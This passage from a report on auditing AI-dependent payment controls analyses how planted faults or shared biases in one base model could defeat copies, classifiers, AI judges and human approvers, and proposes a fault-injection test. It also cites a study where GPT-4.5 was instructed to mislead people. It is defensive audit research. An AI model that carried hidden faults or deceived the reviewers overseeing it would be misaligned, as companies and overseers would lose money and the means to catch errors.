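### The FCA and critical suppliers

The FCA came closest to the question in October 2026, when it published examples of good and poor practice. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA expects firms to stress-test their AI systems, keep fallback options, and understand their dependence on suppliers, including reliance on a single model. A firm that took these expectations seriously could ask which of its controls would survive the loss of that model.

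A firm could also comply by checking that staff can take over when the service is down. That check prepares the firm for an outage, but not for a reviewer that keeps approving bad payments. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* notes that the FCA is not introducing new rules and expects firms to apply the existing ones in proportion to their size and activities.

Its position on reporting may matter more. Legal 500 reports that the FCA's existing duty to report major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. Companies otherwise forget near misses, such as a bad payment that three model reviewers pass but the list of approved payees stops. Reports from many firms would allow the cross-firm comparison that the AI Consortium's members wanted, provided the firms say which models gave the verdicts.

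The UK also has a regime for critical third parties, under which regulators can oversee suppliers that the Treasury designates because their failure would threaten the financial system. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee urged the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud companies by the end of the year, but Breeden wrote in April that it had not yet designated any. The regime is meant to limit the harm when a supplier's services fail or are disrupted. It can make a supplier more reliable, but it doesn't require a bank to check its payment assistant with something else.

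The Committee also asked for stress tests specific to AI. Breeden replied that the Bank was adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests and working with foreign counterparts to study when trading agents might all move in the same direction. Those exercises concern market stability, so a company whose six controls share a single point of failure would be too small to appear in them.

### The EU and California

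The EU AI Act is stricter about individual systems. The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, test it, and make it accurate and robust. Article 15 makes backups optional: robustness "may be achieved through technical redundancy solutions". It doesn't require the backup to differ from the system it protects, so a second copy of the same model could count. Article 14 requires that human overseers be made aware of automation bias, which is relevant to control (e), but awareness won't help an approver who never sees the original invoice.

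These duties may not apply to the payment assistant anyway. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring and decisions about people's creditworthiness, but not paying a company's suppliers. EU lawmakers have also postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 or later. The Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks, which it defines partly by their ability to spread through the products built on a model. But those developers don't know which of their customers use the model to check itself.

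California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have the state keep a public register of people who audit AI systems and accept reports of their misconduct. This would help a company find out who its auditor is, but it would not determine what the audit covers.

### When the auditor uses AI too

Accountants' professional rules have begun to cover AI, mostly by treating it as another tool. The international ethics code for accountants requires them to decide whether using a technology's output is appropriate before they use it. In the UK, the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors, published guidance on AI in audits in June 2025, together with a review of the six largest firms. The firms had procedures for approving tools before staff used them, but they did not formally monitor how the tools affected audit quality.

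Approving each tool separately leaves out its relation to the client's systems. Suppose an audit firm examines the payment company's invoices with an AI tool that has the same base model as the company's assistant. The auditor has no financial interest in the company and so meets the usual tests of independence. The tool would score 0 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale. It may well accept the altered invoice for the same reason the assistant did, and the company would then have a clean audit report as well as its three favourable verdicts and its signature.

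## Which controls would still catch the failure

None of these rules requires the payment company to find out which of its controls would survive a failure of the base model. The company can make a first estimate on paper, as nuclear analysts do, by assuming the failure and checking which controls would still work. The test case is the duplicate invoice with altered payee details. The company has already paid the genuine invoice, and paying the duplicate would send the same amount to a thief's account.

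The base model may have a systematic bias towards accepting invoices that resemble paid ones, or a planted fault that this invoice triggers. Either way, the auditor should assume a very harmful but believable result, where the assistant drafts the payment and writes a tidy summary that omits the change of account number.

### The six controls in turn

Control (a), the second copy, may catch the odd payment if the model is biased, but it is likely to fail when it reads the trigger of a planted fault. An auditor should give it no credit in either case.

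Control (b), the classifier, might still work, because the experiments on planted faults didn't test whether a fault in a compromised base model carries over into a classifier. The company has to prove that it works, and the auditor should count (b) as failed until then.

Control (c), the other vendor's reviewer, may well share a bias with the first vendor's model. If the two models have separate lineages, it won't share a fault that someone planted in the first model's weights, but it may not recognise the resulting action as wrong, like the guardrails that Boisvert and colleagues tested.

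Control (d) holds the payment whatever is wrong with the model, because the account number doesn't match the one on the approved list. The staff member in control (e) sees only the summary and approves the payment.

In control (f), accounts staff find nothing wrong, because the books match the bank statement. They would notice the theft if they also compared the books with the supplier's statement, which would list one payment for this invoice while the books list two.

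| Control | What it takes from the model | Works if the model is biased? | Works if the fault is planted? | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Second copy | All its weights | No | No | Strong for shared errors; no joint test of a planted fault |
| (b) Classifier | Its starting weights | Assume not | Assume not | Moderate, and mostly from agents |
| (c) Other vendor's model | Nothing, if the lineages are separate | Sometimes | Possibly | Moderate for bias, weak for planted faults |
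| (d) Limits and payee list | Nothing, if people control the code and the list | Yes | Yes | Strong by logic, for this invoice only |
| (e) Approval from a summary | All the evidence | No | No | Moderate, from other kinds of work |
| (f) Monthly reconciliation | The entries in the books | No | No | Strong by logic |

The company can rely on only one of its six controls to stop this payment. If the duplicate had kept the supplier's real account number and its amount had been below the limit, none of the controls would reliably have stopped it. A fixed rule that rejects invoice numbers the company has already paid would catch many such duplicates, but not those with a new invoice number.

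A planted fault also makes permissions more important. A biased model misjudges the invoices it receives, whereas a planted fault could make the assistant misuse any tool it has. If the assistant can add accounts to the approved list, the auditor has to assume that it will, in which case control (d) also fails.

### Hidden dependencies

Control (d) survives in the table on the assumption that people wrote the rule, maintain the list and chose the limits. A control that calls no model can still depend on one in at least five ways.

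The model may have written the program that compares account numbers with the approved list. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, reports that the company's model Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. This is Anthropic's own measurement, and it covers who wrote the code, not how many defects the code had. If other companies work the same way, a model will probably have written this program.

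Suppose that program treats a blank account number as a match. It gives the same answer every time, so an inventory would list it as a fixed rule. If the same model also wrote the tests, they may leave out the blank field, and the program would pass them all. A later fault in the model can't change the finished program, which is an advantage over controls (a) and (b), but an existing error stays until someone finds it.

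Ordinary review and testing reduce this risk but don't remove it. Knight and Leveson's 27 programs had all passed an entry test and still shared faults. People who supervise a programming agent also get used to approving its requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests from Claude Code, its programming agent. According to Hyrax, a website that relays Anthropic's data, users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they seem to read plans more critically than small, frequent requests.

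The problem is easy to remedy for a rule as small as (d). Someone who hasn't seen the code writes test cases from the payment policy, including a blank account number, a number with one wrong digit and an amount one cent over the limit. A second person reads the whole program. Nobody can read the whole of a large accounting system, which is a good reason to keep the important rules short and separate from everything else.

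A model can also prepare the evidence that a checker reads. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports that a false claim from an earlier screening step can change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge can inspect the evidence directly. Suppressing the influence of earlier claims also removes some helpful corrections.

In cases about cloud systems, Yang found that a DeepSeek judge failed to block seven of 87 bad actions when it saw only the action, but blocked all 87 when it also saw a description written by a person. In a payment system, the assistant may write that description. Even control (d) can rely on the assistant in this way if it checks a field that the assistant filled in for the reviewer, so it should check the account number in the instruction that goes to the bank.

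Thresholds are another way to catch the failure. *The Self-Driving Portfolio*, by Ang, Azimbayev and Kim (2026), describes 44 AI agents that together propose how an institution should invest. People write a policy statement with some hard limits and some targets that the agents may miss if they explain why. In the example run, the agents chose a portfolio with an expected volatility of 7.54%, below the target band of 8% to 12%, and a simulated worst loss of 25.6%, above the target maximum of 25%. These misses are small, and investment committees work this way too. But a limit that a model can override with an explanation offers little protection once the model's explanations are no longer reliable.

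One of those agents also rewrites the code and instructions of the others. A person must approve its larger changes but not its smaller ones, and it can't edit the policy statement or the compliance instructions. The payment company should likewise prevent its assistant from editing the payee list and limits. It should also keep the assistant from deciding which changes count as small.

Fourth, a human check may depend on the model to choose which cases the person sees. Suppose a reviewing model flags 90 of every 100 bad payments and an employee catches 80% of those, or 72. If the base model fails and the reviewing model flags nothing, the employee catches none, however careful they are. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls this an omission error, meaning that someone fails to act because the AI didn't prompt them to. If a simple program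 also sent the employee a random 5% of all payments, they would see about five of the 100 bad ones and catch about four. That would prevent few losses, but it could reveal that the reviewing model has stopped flagging bad payments.

Finally, a model may have trained the checker, even if all the training labels came from people. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) describes five reviewers who looked for faults in AI-generated video advertisements while an AI judge's findings were on screen. They accepted 75% of its findings about products. Only 46% of those findings were correct when measured against labels from people who hadn't seen the judge's output. When reviewers accepted a finding, they kept the judge's description of the problem 91% of the time.

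A new checker trained on those reviewers' decisions would learn many of the judge's mistakes. The same applies to a fraud detector trained on past payment approvals, if the approvers worked from the assistant's summaries. Even a simple statistical program from another supplier could learn the base model's bias this way.

### How often people accept wrong advice

Most companies would point to control (e) if asked what happens when the AI is wrong. The experimental results are discouraging, at least when the person sees the model's conclusion and has little time.

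*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

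| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The gap overstates the harm somewhat, because the correct suggestions probably helped. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites another study of 223 health professionals, who were significantly less accurate with wrong AI advice than with none. The paper also reports that people defer to an AI more as its output gets harder to check.

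A biased model causes this damage repeatedly and in the same direction. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from language models helped less experienced doctors but not specialists. Biased lists sharply reduced that benefit, and further reasoning by the model didn't restore it.

People might learn to distrust a model that keeps making mistakes. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 difficult questions, mostly about science and probability, and then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first experiment, 123 students talked to GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for an assigned answer. On the first four questions, it was always right for some students, right half the time for others,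 and always wrong for the rest.

When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people couldn't tell which assistant to trust. Feedback didn't fully protect people, though. In the first experiment, even after the always-wrong assistant had misled students on four questions and been exposed each time, it persuaded 61% of them on the fifth, where they were least sure of themselves.

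These students were also poor at working out why the assistant was wrong. They rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely, although the researchers had told the model to mislead them. An employee who notices a few strange payment drafts is therefore unlikely to realise that someone planted the fault.

This is a harsh test, because GPT-4.5 was told to be persuasive and the questions were ones people usually find hard. Written hints were much less persuasive than conversations, and a payment summary is more like a hint. But an approver gets less feedback than the students did. If the company discovers a wrong payment a month later, the person who approved it may never hear about it.

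Human approval becomes less reliable with repetition. Anthropic had testers approve or reject commands from its programming agent, some of them dangerous. According to Hyrax, the testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier stopped 937 (89%). The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was arguing for its own classifier, so outsiders should repeat the test before anyone relies on the exact numbers.

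Given such figures, a company could reasonably replace the person with the classifier, which would probably do better on ordinary mistakes. But if the classifier shares the agent's base model, an auditor who assumes that model has failed can't count on the 89%. The tired employee's 5% offers little protection either, so the company needs another control whichever it chooses.

### Judging first and seeing the evidence

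Having people form their own view before they see the model's offers little protection if that view is a guess. Jones and colleagues' participants answered every question before any conversation. In the first experiment, they still switched to the assistant's answer on 79% of the final questions. Their average confidence in their first answers to those questions was only 21%, and across the experiment, people who were more confident were harder to persuade.

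Human oversight may help more when people look at the evidence before they see the AI's output. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people four products from Amazon. Each person rated a product after reading its description, again after reading an AI summary of customer reviews, and again after reading some of the reviews themselves. In half the design, the reviews came before the summary. According to their fitted model, the summary moved people's opinion by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when they read it before the reviews, and by about 0.4 when they read it after. The reviews had a similar effect in either order.

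Participants said they found the reviews more helpful, even when the summary had influenced them more. The experiment measured opinions, which have no correct answer, so it can't show that reading the evidence first prevents errors. It does suggest that an approver should open the invoice before the summary, and that asking approvers whether the summary influences them isn't a reliable way to tell.

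The most encouraging result comes from a task similar to checking invoices. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, had 66 law students check court files from debt collection cases. The students had ten minutes to decide whether a file of about 55 pages met seven legal requirements. Some had an AI assistant that gave a recommendation on each requirement, with quotations from the file. A program confirmed that each quotation appeared in the file, and the students could open the original page.

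Students with the assistant were right 5.3 percentage points more often and took 25.9% less time. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, though they tended to catch slightly fewer than students working alone. They did far better at this than the radiologists, plausibly because they could check a claim against its source. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises earlier research that is consistent with this. In that research, explanations made people accept right and wrong advice alike, but people accepted advice blindly less often when checking was made more worthwhile.

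But this assistant was working properly and gave the right answer between 87% and 98% of the time, depending on the requirement. An employee also couldn't detect an omission by checking the quotations. A failed model could quote the invoice number, amount and delivery date correctly but never mention the account number.

These results favour a different version of control (e). The employee would open the original invoice and the approved supplier record, type in the payee, account number and amount, and only then see the summary. A simple program would compare their entries with the draft. This takes time, so a fixed rule should require it only for risky payments, such as large ones and those to recently changed accounts. None of these experiments tested payment approval, so the company would have to measure how much the change helps.

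It also helps to keep the employee's view separate from the model's, even if the model is more accurate. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) argues that human mistakes are spread across people with different knowledge, whereas AI mistakes are correlated. That advantage can disappear when everyone reads the same AI output. In the study of video advertisements, one reviewer marked far fewer scenes as faulty than another when neither could see the AI judge's findings. With the findings on screen, the first reviewer marked 59% of scenes and the colleagues who reviewed the same advertisements marked 64%. This compares very few people, but a company that paid several employees to approve payments from the same summary could easily get the same opinion from all of them.

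### Checks that don't rely on a model's verdict

Other controls compare a payment, or the software that sends it, with something the model didn't decide. The next table shows what they can do.

| Check | What it catches | When | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside records, such as a supplier's statement or a call to a known number | Altered accounts and second payments | Before payment for a call; weeks later for a statement | Errors that the outside record also contains |
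| Permission and spending limits | Forbidden actions and amounts over the limit | Before payment | Wrong payments within the limits |
| Formal proof | Any way the program could break a written rule | Before the program goes into use | A wrong rule or wrong data |
| Program tests | Errors on the inputs tested | Before the program goes into use | Errors on other inputs |
| Reading the model's internal activity | Patterns that resemble known faults | Before payment, if it runs on every case | Faults with no known pattern |
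| Monitoring of outcomes | Losses that somebody notices | Days to months later | Losses that nobody reports |

Most of these controls are justified by how they work and by long use elsewhere, but there is little experimental evidence of how well they work once the language model has failed. Yang's measurements of rules, for instance, cover text patterns but not limits on what an agent may do.

An outside record is useful only if it reaches the checker without passing through the assistant. If an employee calls the phone number on the altered invoice, the thief may answer, so the employee needs to use the number the company already had on file.

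Spending limits work immediately, but a limit on each payment doesn't limit the total. With a limit of $10,000 and 50 payments a day, a failed assistant could send out $500,000 daily without breaking the rule. A limit on the daily total gives the company a figure for its worst case:

$$\text{largest loss} = \text{daily limit} \times \text{days until someone notices}$$

If the daily limit is $20,000 and a check takes 20 working days to find the problem, the company could lose $400,000. If staff checked effectively every day, it would lose about $20,000. A slow check is therefore more useful when the limit is tight, and neither control can replace the other.

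Limits must also be narrow enough to exclude bad outputs. In Ang and colleagues' system, a model's estimate of an investment's return must fall within the range that several standard formulas produce. For US growth shares, that range was 3.2% to 13.3%, so the rule would have allowed a very poor estimate. But narrow limits need more upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes, which confine an agent to a closed environment, as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability.

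Formal proof is an unusual control because it can still work when the failed model writes the proof. The company first states a rule precisely, such as "no payment leaves unless its account number matches the one on file". The proof then establishes that the program obeys the rule for every possible input, and a small, separate program checks each step. If the model writes an invalid proof, the checker rejects it. The checker can't tell whether the rule is the right one, so a person has to write the rule or at least understand it. The proof also doesn't show that the account number on file is correct.

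Reading a model's internal activity can be quick and doesn't depend on what the model writes. But it requires access to the model's weights or internal signals, which a customer renting a model usually lacks, and a knowledge gap may leave no distinctive pattern. In the audits by Sheshadri and colleagues, tools of this kind did worse than varied questioning, so for now an auditor should use them to raise suspicion but not count them as controls that stop payments.

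Monitoring outcomes can catch a failure even when nobody knows its cause. Users of the flattering GPT-4o update exposed its fault within about two days. But this control relies on somebody noticing the problem and having a reason to report it. In the test case, neither the thief nor the real supplier, which has already been paid for the genuine invoice, has a reason to complain.

### What diversity costs

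Ang and colleagues warn that if all their agents share one language model, its errors could turn 21 apparently different methods into "a single hidden bet". They recommend combining models from several developers with fixed calculations. The payment company could use another vendor's model, an older model, or a method without a language model.

Another vendor's model is the best protection of the three against a fault planted in one vendor's weights, as long as it can still interpret a complicated invoice. It is much less dependable against mistakes that both vendors' models share. An older model helps only if it wasn't built from the same faulty model or trained on the same faulty data, and a previous version from the same developer often was. Fixed rules complemented AI judges best in Yang's tests, but they are much weaker in areas they weren't written for.

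The main cost is that the more diverse checker may be the weaker one. Suppose a copy of the assistant's model misses 10% of bad payments in normal conditions and all of them when the base model fails. A less capable model of different lineage misses 25% in both situations. If *s* is the share of bad payments that come from a failure of the base model, the copy misses

$$0.10(1-s) + s = 0.10 + 0.90s$$

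The two are equal when *s* is one sixth, or about 17%. Below that, a company with room for only one reviewer would let fewer bad payments through by using the copy. It might still prefer the weaker model, because base-model failures can cause many losses at once, whereas ordinary mistakes happen one at a time.

Using both brings more false alarms. Yang's DeepSeek judge stopped 13 of 58 harmless actions (22%) on the cloud cases when it saw only the action. A payment reviewer with that rate would hold more than 2,000 of every 10,000 good payments. Staff would have to clear them, and if they tire as quickly as Anthropic's testers did, they would soon approve bad payments too. A second vendor can therefore weaken control (e) while strengthening the rest of the stack. The company should measure a new reviewer's false alarm rate on its own invoices before letting the reviewer hold payments.

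Every extra supplier also receives copies of invoices and bank details, needs its own login, and changes its model on its own schedule. Someone has to review its security and track which version is running. The company can reduce the danger by allowing the new reviewer to read documents and hold payments, but never to release a payment or edit the payee list. A thief who took over the second supplier's system could steal information and delay payments, but couldn't use it to send themselves money.

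## How an auditor can test for it

The verdicts on the six controls so far are judgements about one invoice. To get a measurement, an auditor can put many known bad payments through a copy of the process and count how many the controls still stop when the base model has failed. The test has seven steps:

1. Record the lineage of every control, and log the model version that actually answers each call.
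2. Assume that the base model fails, and mark every control that depends on it. Mark any control of unknown lineage too.
3. Build an isolated copy of the process, with no connection to the bank, and put seeded faults through it. A seeded fault is a known error that the auditor adds on purpose, here a payment the company should not make. Include good payments as well, to count false alarms.
4. Force every marked control to approve, run the same payments again, and count how many bad ones the other controls stop.
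5. Run them again with a stand-in for the base model that has a known, harmless bias.
6. Replace the shared model with an unrelated one and compare the results on the same payments.
7. Report how many bad payments got past the whole stack in each run, and not only each control's own score.

The remaining catch rate is the share of seeded faults that the other controls stop in step 4. No published study appears to have run all seven steps on one control stack, but researchers have tried most of them separately.

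Engineers usually inject faults rather than wait for real failures to study. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of faults in the messages between AI agents, explains that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to study by watching a live system, whereas a tester who injects them can choose the conditions and repeat them.

### What to record before the test

Besides the silent switches between versions of Opus, Yang found that all 1,638 requests for "deepseek-chat" went to a model called deepseek-v4-flash. The auditor should therefore log the model requested, the model served, the time, the settings, the full input and the verdict for every call.

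Nobody can fill in a missing field later. Chen kept the results of all 67 models but not the text of the questions, so Chen couldn't use that data to train a program that picks the best model for each question.

The auditor decides which controls to mark by asking whose weights produce each control's verdict and who wrote what the control reads. In the payment company, the auditor marks (a), (b), (e) and (f). That leaves (c), the other vendor's reviewer, and (d), the limits and payee list.

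The auditor also has to define what counts as a catch before the test begins. In the example below, a control catches a payment only if it stops the money from leaving, so the monthly reconciliation in (f) can't catch any. Payments it flags later belong in a separate column.

### Making seeded faults realistic

If the auditor adds only altered invoices, the assistant may notice some of them and draft no payment, leaving the controls nothing to check. So the auditor also has to insert finished drafts with the wrong payee or amount. Research tools for testing agents intervene at similar points. The software in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can add faults to messages between agents, calls to a language model and calls to other tools. It saves matching records of the runs with and without the fault, but a person still has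 to compare them.

The score depends heavily on which faults the auditor chooses. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agent configurations on twelve types of fault, ten times each, using software that changes the responses an agent receives from its tools. The agents passed 92% of the tests in which a tool malfunctioned and 92% of those involving security, but only 48% of those in which a tool returned poor data. An auditor who mostly simulated outages could give a process a good score and learn little about how it handles wrong information that looks normal.

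Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, a benchmark for methods of auditing agents, set five conditions that planted faults must meet before the results count as evidence:

- the fault matches a documented kind of failure;
- a detector can't easily find it from marks left by the way testers made it;
- the faulty and normal records are otherwise statistically comparable;
- the labels don't depend on any detector's verdict;
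- people have confirmed that it is a real fault.

Zhao and colleagues' own planted faults didn't pass. In the first set, the edit left an inconsistency in the record, and a program that checked only for that inconsistency found it every time. The second set no longer had this problem, but the evidence on the first three conditions was inconclusive and nobody had yet done the human check. Zhao and colleagues didn't count either set as evidence, which is the right approach for an auditor whose test cases turn out to be flawed.

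They found a similar problem in data they hadn't planted. One task was to find permissions that an agent did not need, and in one of the six sources the needed permission always came first in the list. A rule based only on position found all 510 unneeded permissions without a false alarm.

Seeded payments could have the same weakness if they all came from one invoice template or had newer file dates than the real ones. A reviewer might then stop them for a reason that wouldn't apply to a genuine bad payment. To check, the auditor can test whether a simple program can separate seeded payments from ordinary ones using only details such as file dates and sizes. If it can, the auditor has to remake the cases. Accounts staff who didn't help write the cases should also confirm that each payment is wrong.

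Even a realistic fault can fail to reach the controls. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five agent systems with ten types of fault, and compared every faulty run with a clean run on the same input to confirm that the fault had a measurable effect. This worked for most types. But when a message between agents was delayed by 15 seconds, the faulty runs measured anywhere from 3 seconds faster to 26 seconds slower than the clean ones, because the agents' own working time varied so much. In a payment test, a connector might cut off the page with the altered account number, so the auditor needs to check what each control received.

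### Forcing approval, with a worked example

The auditor can force an approval with software that discards a control's verdict and sends an approval to the next step. This requires access to the company's software but not to the model. Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of override for one of their ten faults, in which a guardrail passes a request it should have blocked.

Their results also show why reading the logs is a poor substitute for this test. They gave language models the records of single runs, with the labels removed, and asked which of the ten faults had occurred. The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, was right 24.8% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing. The bypassed guardrail was almost impossible to identify, even for that model, because a wrong approval looks like any other approval in the log. Providing a clean run for comparison didn't solve the problem.

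In a hypothetical example, an auditor puts 200 bad payments through the isolated copy. With every control working normally, the stack stops 196. The auditor then forces (a), (b) and (e) to approve, leaves (f) out because it acts too late, and runs the same payments again. Controls (c) and (d) stop 120.

| Type of bad payment | Number | Stopped by the full stack | Stopped by (c) and (d) alone |
|---|---|---|---|
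| Account number not on the approved list | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Amount above the limit | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Duplicate invoice, approved account, below the limit | 60 | 58 | 18 |
| Amount differs from the order, below the limit | 60 | 58 | 22 |
| Total | 200 | 196 | 120 |

The remaining catch rate is 120 out of 200, or 60%, with a 95% interval of about 53% to 67%. The joint miss rate rises from 2% to 40% when the base model fails. A manager who had seen only the first result would expect four bad payments in 200 to get through, but 80 would get through if the model failed.

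The interval covers only the random variation in choosing 200 payments from the same mix, not the choice of mix, which matters more here. The fixed rules in (d) stop all 80 payments of the first two types. Only (c) can stop the other 120, and it stops 40 (33%). If the first two types made up a fifth of the test instead of two fifths, the remaining catch rate would be about 47% with the same controls. The auditor should therefore report each type separately and explain why the mix resembles what the company faces.

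If the vendor refused to disclose which base model (c) is built on, the auditor would have to force (c) to approve as well, and the remaining catch rate would fall to 40%. The company could cite that figure when it asks the vendor for this information.

### A biased stand-in and an unrelated replacement

Forced approval changes only the verdicts, so the working model still writes the summaries. If a summary mentions a changed amount, control (c) may stop the payment for that reason. The 60% could then be too high, because a failed model might not have mentioned the change. Step 5 tests for this kind of hidden dependency.

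The auditor replaces the base model with a stand-in that has a bias everyone involved knows about, such as treating any invoice with a round total as correct. The stand-in runs only inside the isolated copy, and its bias should be easy to notice and do little harm if the model gets out.

Suppose 60 of the 200 invented payments have round totals. In step 4, controls (c) and (d) stopped 36 of these and 84 of the other 140. When the stand-in writes the summaries and the marked controls are again forced to approve, (c) and (d) stop only 24 of the 60 but still stop 84 of the 140. The 12 lost catches show that one of the supposedly independent controls relies on something the model wrote. Some other change in the system is less likely to have caused the drop, because catches among the other 140 payments did not fall. The remaining catch rate is 54%. The company can look for the dependency by giving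 (c) the original invoice without the summary.

The auditor can also run the stand-in without forcing anything, to see whether (a) and (b) share its bias. Control (a) is easy to test because it uses the same weights. To test (b), somebody has to build a new classifier from the stand-in with the original training data. If the vendor won't do this, (b) stays marked as failed.

*How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes the nearest published experiment, which damaged a model at random by flipping two bits in a single weight, as a hardware error might. The damaged weight stayed in place for every call in a run, while the tools and the rest of the software worked normally. Each of 218 tasks had between 15 and 25 damaged runs and between 8 and 13 clean ones, for a total of 6,814 runs. The repeated clean runs are worth copying because a model's output can vary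 even when nothing is wrong. However, random damage is a poor imitation of a consistent bias, and the study tested agents rather than a stack of controls.

Step 6 has a closer precedent in an experiment on pairs of agents by Bhardwaj and colleagues. Replacing one of two identical models with a different one weakened the link between the agents' failures in all six comparisons. The researchers had fixed their main hypotheses in advance, and they scored every task with a program rather than a model. They also kept one pair of agents unchanged in every version of the experiment. That pair showed no significant change in any of 15 comparisons, which is good evidence that the replacement caused the weaker link in the pairs that were changed.

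The payment auditor can use (c) and (d) as the unchanged pair. If their verdicts on the same drafts change between runs, the comparison isn't reliable, because a provider may have updated a model or someone may have edited the payee list.

Both runs use the same payments, so the auditor can compare the stacks by counting the payments that get through in only one run. Suppose that, in a larger invented test of 3,000 bad payments, 60 get past the stack with the shared model, 36 get past the stack with the replacement, and 20 of these get past both. Then 40 get past only the first stack and 16 get past only the second. If the replacement made no difference, these 56 would split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.2% of the time. The auditor still has to compare the two models' individual miss rates, because a better model would reduce joint misses even if it shared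 every weakness of the old one.

### Referrals and difficult payments

In Yang's tests, counting "send to a human" as a catch made some stacks look much better than they were. Suppose that (c) referred 20 of the 120 caught payments to the employee in control (e) and blocked the rest. Because the auditor has forced (e) to approve, those 20 payments go out. On a strict count, which excludes referrals, the remaining catch rate is 50%, with an interval of about 43% to 57%. The auditor should report the rates with and without referrals, and use the lower one unless a test shows that employees who receive referrals open the original invoice.

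The auditor does not need to adjust the remaining catch rate for difficulty, since the company loses the money whether a payment got through because of a shared blind spot or because it was hard for everyone to catch. The adjustment is useful when the auditor wants to explain the joint misses and choose a remedy.

Take the 120 bad payments in the example that the fixed rules can't stop. Control (c) misses 80 of them. Suppose that (a), working normally, misses 30. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss about 20, but the test finds 26. Experienced accounts staff now sort the payments by difficulty without seeing any model's verdict, so that a blind spot the models share doesn't count as difficulty:

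| Group | Payments | Missed by (a) | Missed by (c) | Expected joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult | 40 | 24 | 36 | 21.6 |
| Easy | 80 | 6 | 44 | 3.3 |
| Total | 120 | 30 | 80 | 24.9 |

Within each group, the expected number of joint misses is the product of the two miss counts divided by the number of payments. Difficulty accounts for about five of the six extra joint misses, so replacing (c) with a more distantly related model might not help much. A clearer purchase order or a new fixed rule could help more. The one unexplained joint miss is no evidence for or against a shared cause, because the numbers are so small.

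### How many payments the test needs

An auditor can tell a remaining catch rate of 60% from one of 90% with 200 payments, which give an uncertainty of about seven percentage points either way. The auditor would need 800 payments to halve that uncertainty, and far more to show that joint misses are very rare.

If the true joint miss rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no joint miss in $n$ independent payments is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes the chance 5%:

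$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it to plan safety studies. In *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, for example, finding no liver problems among 1,250 patients would have put the true rate below 2.4 per 1,000. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples larger than 30, and says readers should also ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm.

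An auditor who wants to show a joint miss rate below 0.1% therefore needs about 3,000 bad payments without a single joint miss. The 4,600 trials in the earlier calculation by Littlewood and colleagues come from requiring 99% confidence. Every joint miss raises the number:

| Joint misses found | Payments needed to show a rate below 1% | Payments needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
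| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 10,500 |

A perfect result on a small test proves little. On the first of Yang's three sets, the rules and the judge never both missed the same bad action, whichever judge was used. But the set had only 129 bad actions, so the true rate of shared misses could have been as high as 2.3%, and Yang reported only bounds for those pairings.

The payments also have to be different from one another. An auditor could generate 3,000 test payments by changing the names and dates on 30 originals, but if the controls treat all versions of an original alike, the test is only as informative as one with about 30 payments, and the bound is roughly 10%. Running one payment through the stack 100 times has the same problem, because it only shows how consistent the controls are on that payment.

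Another easy mistake is to keep adding payments and stop as soon as the bound looks good, which makes the stated 95% confidence too high. The auditor should fix the number of payments in advance or use a method that allows for checking the results repeatedly. Bhardwaj and colleagues provide such a method for companies that monitor their agents continuously. In their checks, it wrongly certified a system at most 4.71% of the time, within the 5% it was designed to allow.

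Software can process 3,000 test payments quickly, but the employee in control (e) would need 100 hours at two minutes each. The forced run doesn't take this time because (e) approves everything. For the normal run, the auditor can give employees a random sample of the drafts that got past the automated controls. These should be mixed with many good ones, because an employee who noticed that half of the payments were wrong would check them far more carefully than usual.

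### What seeding achieved in software and at airports

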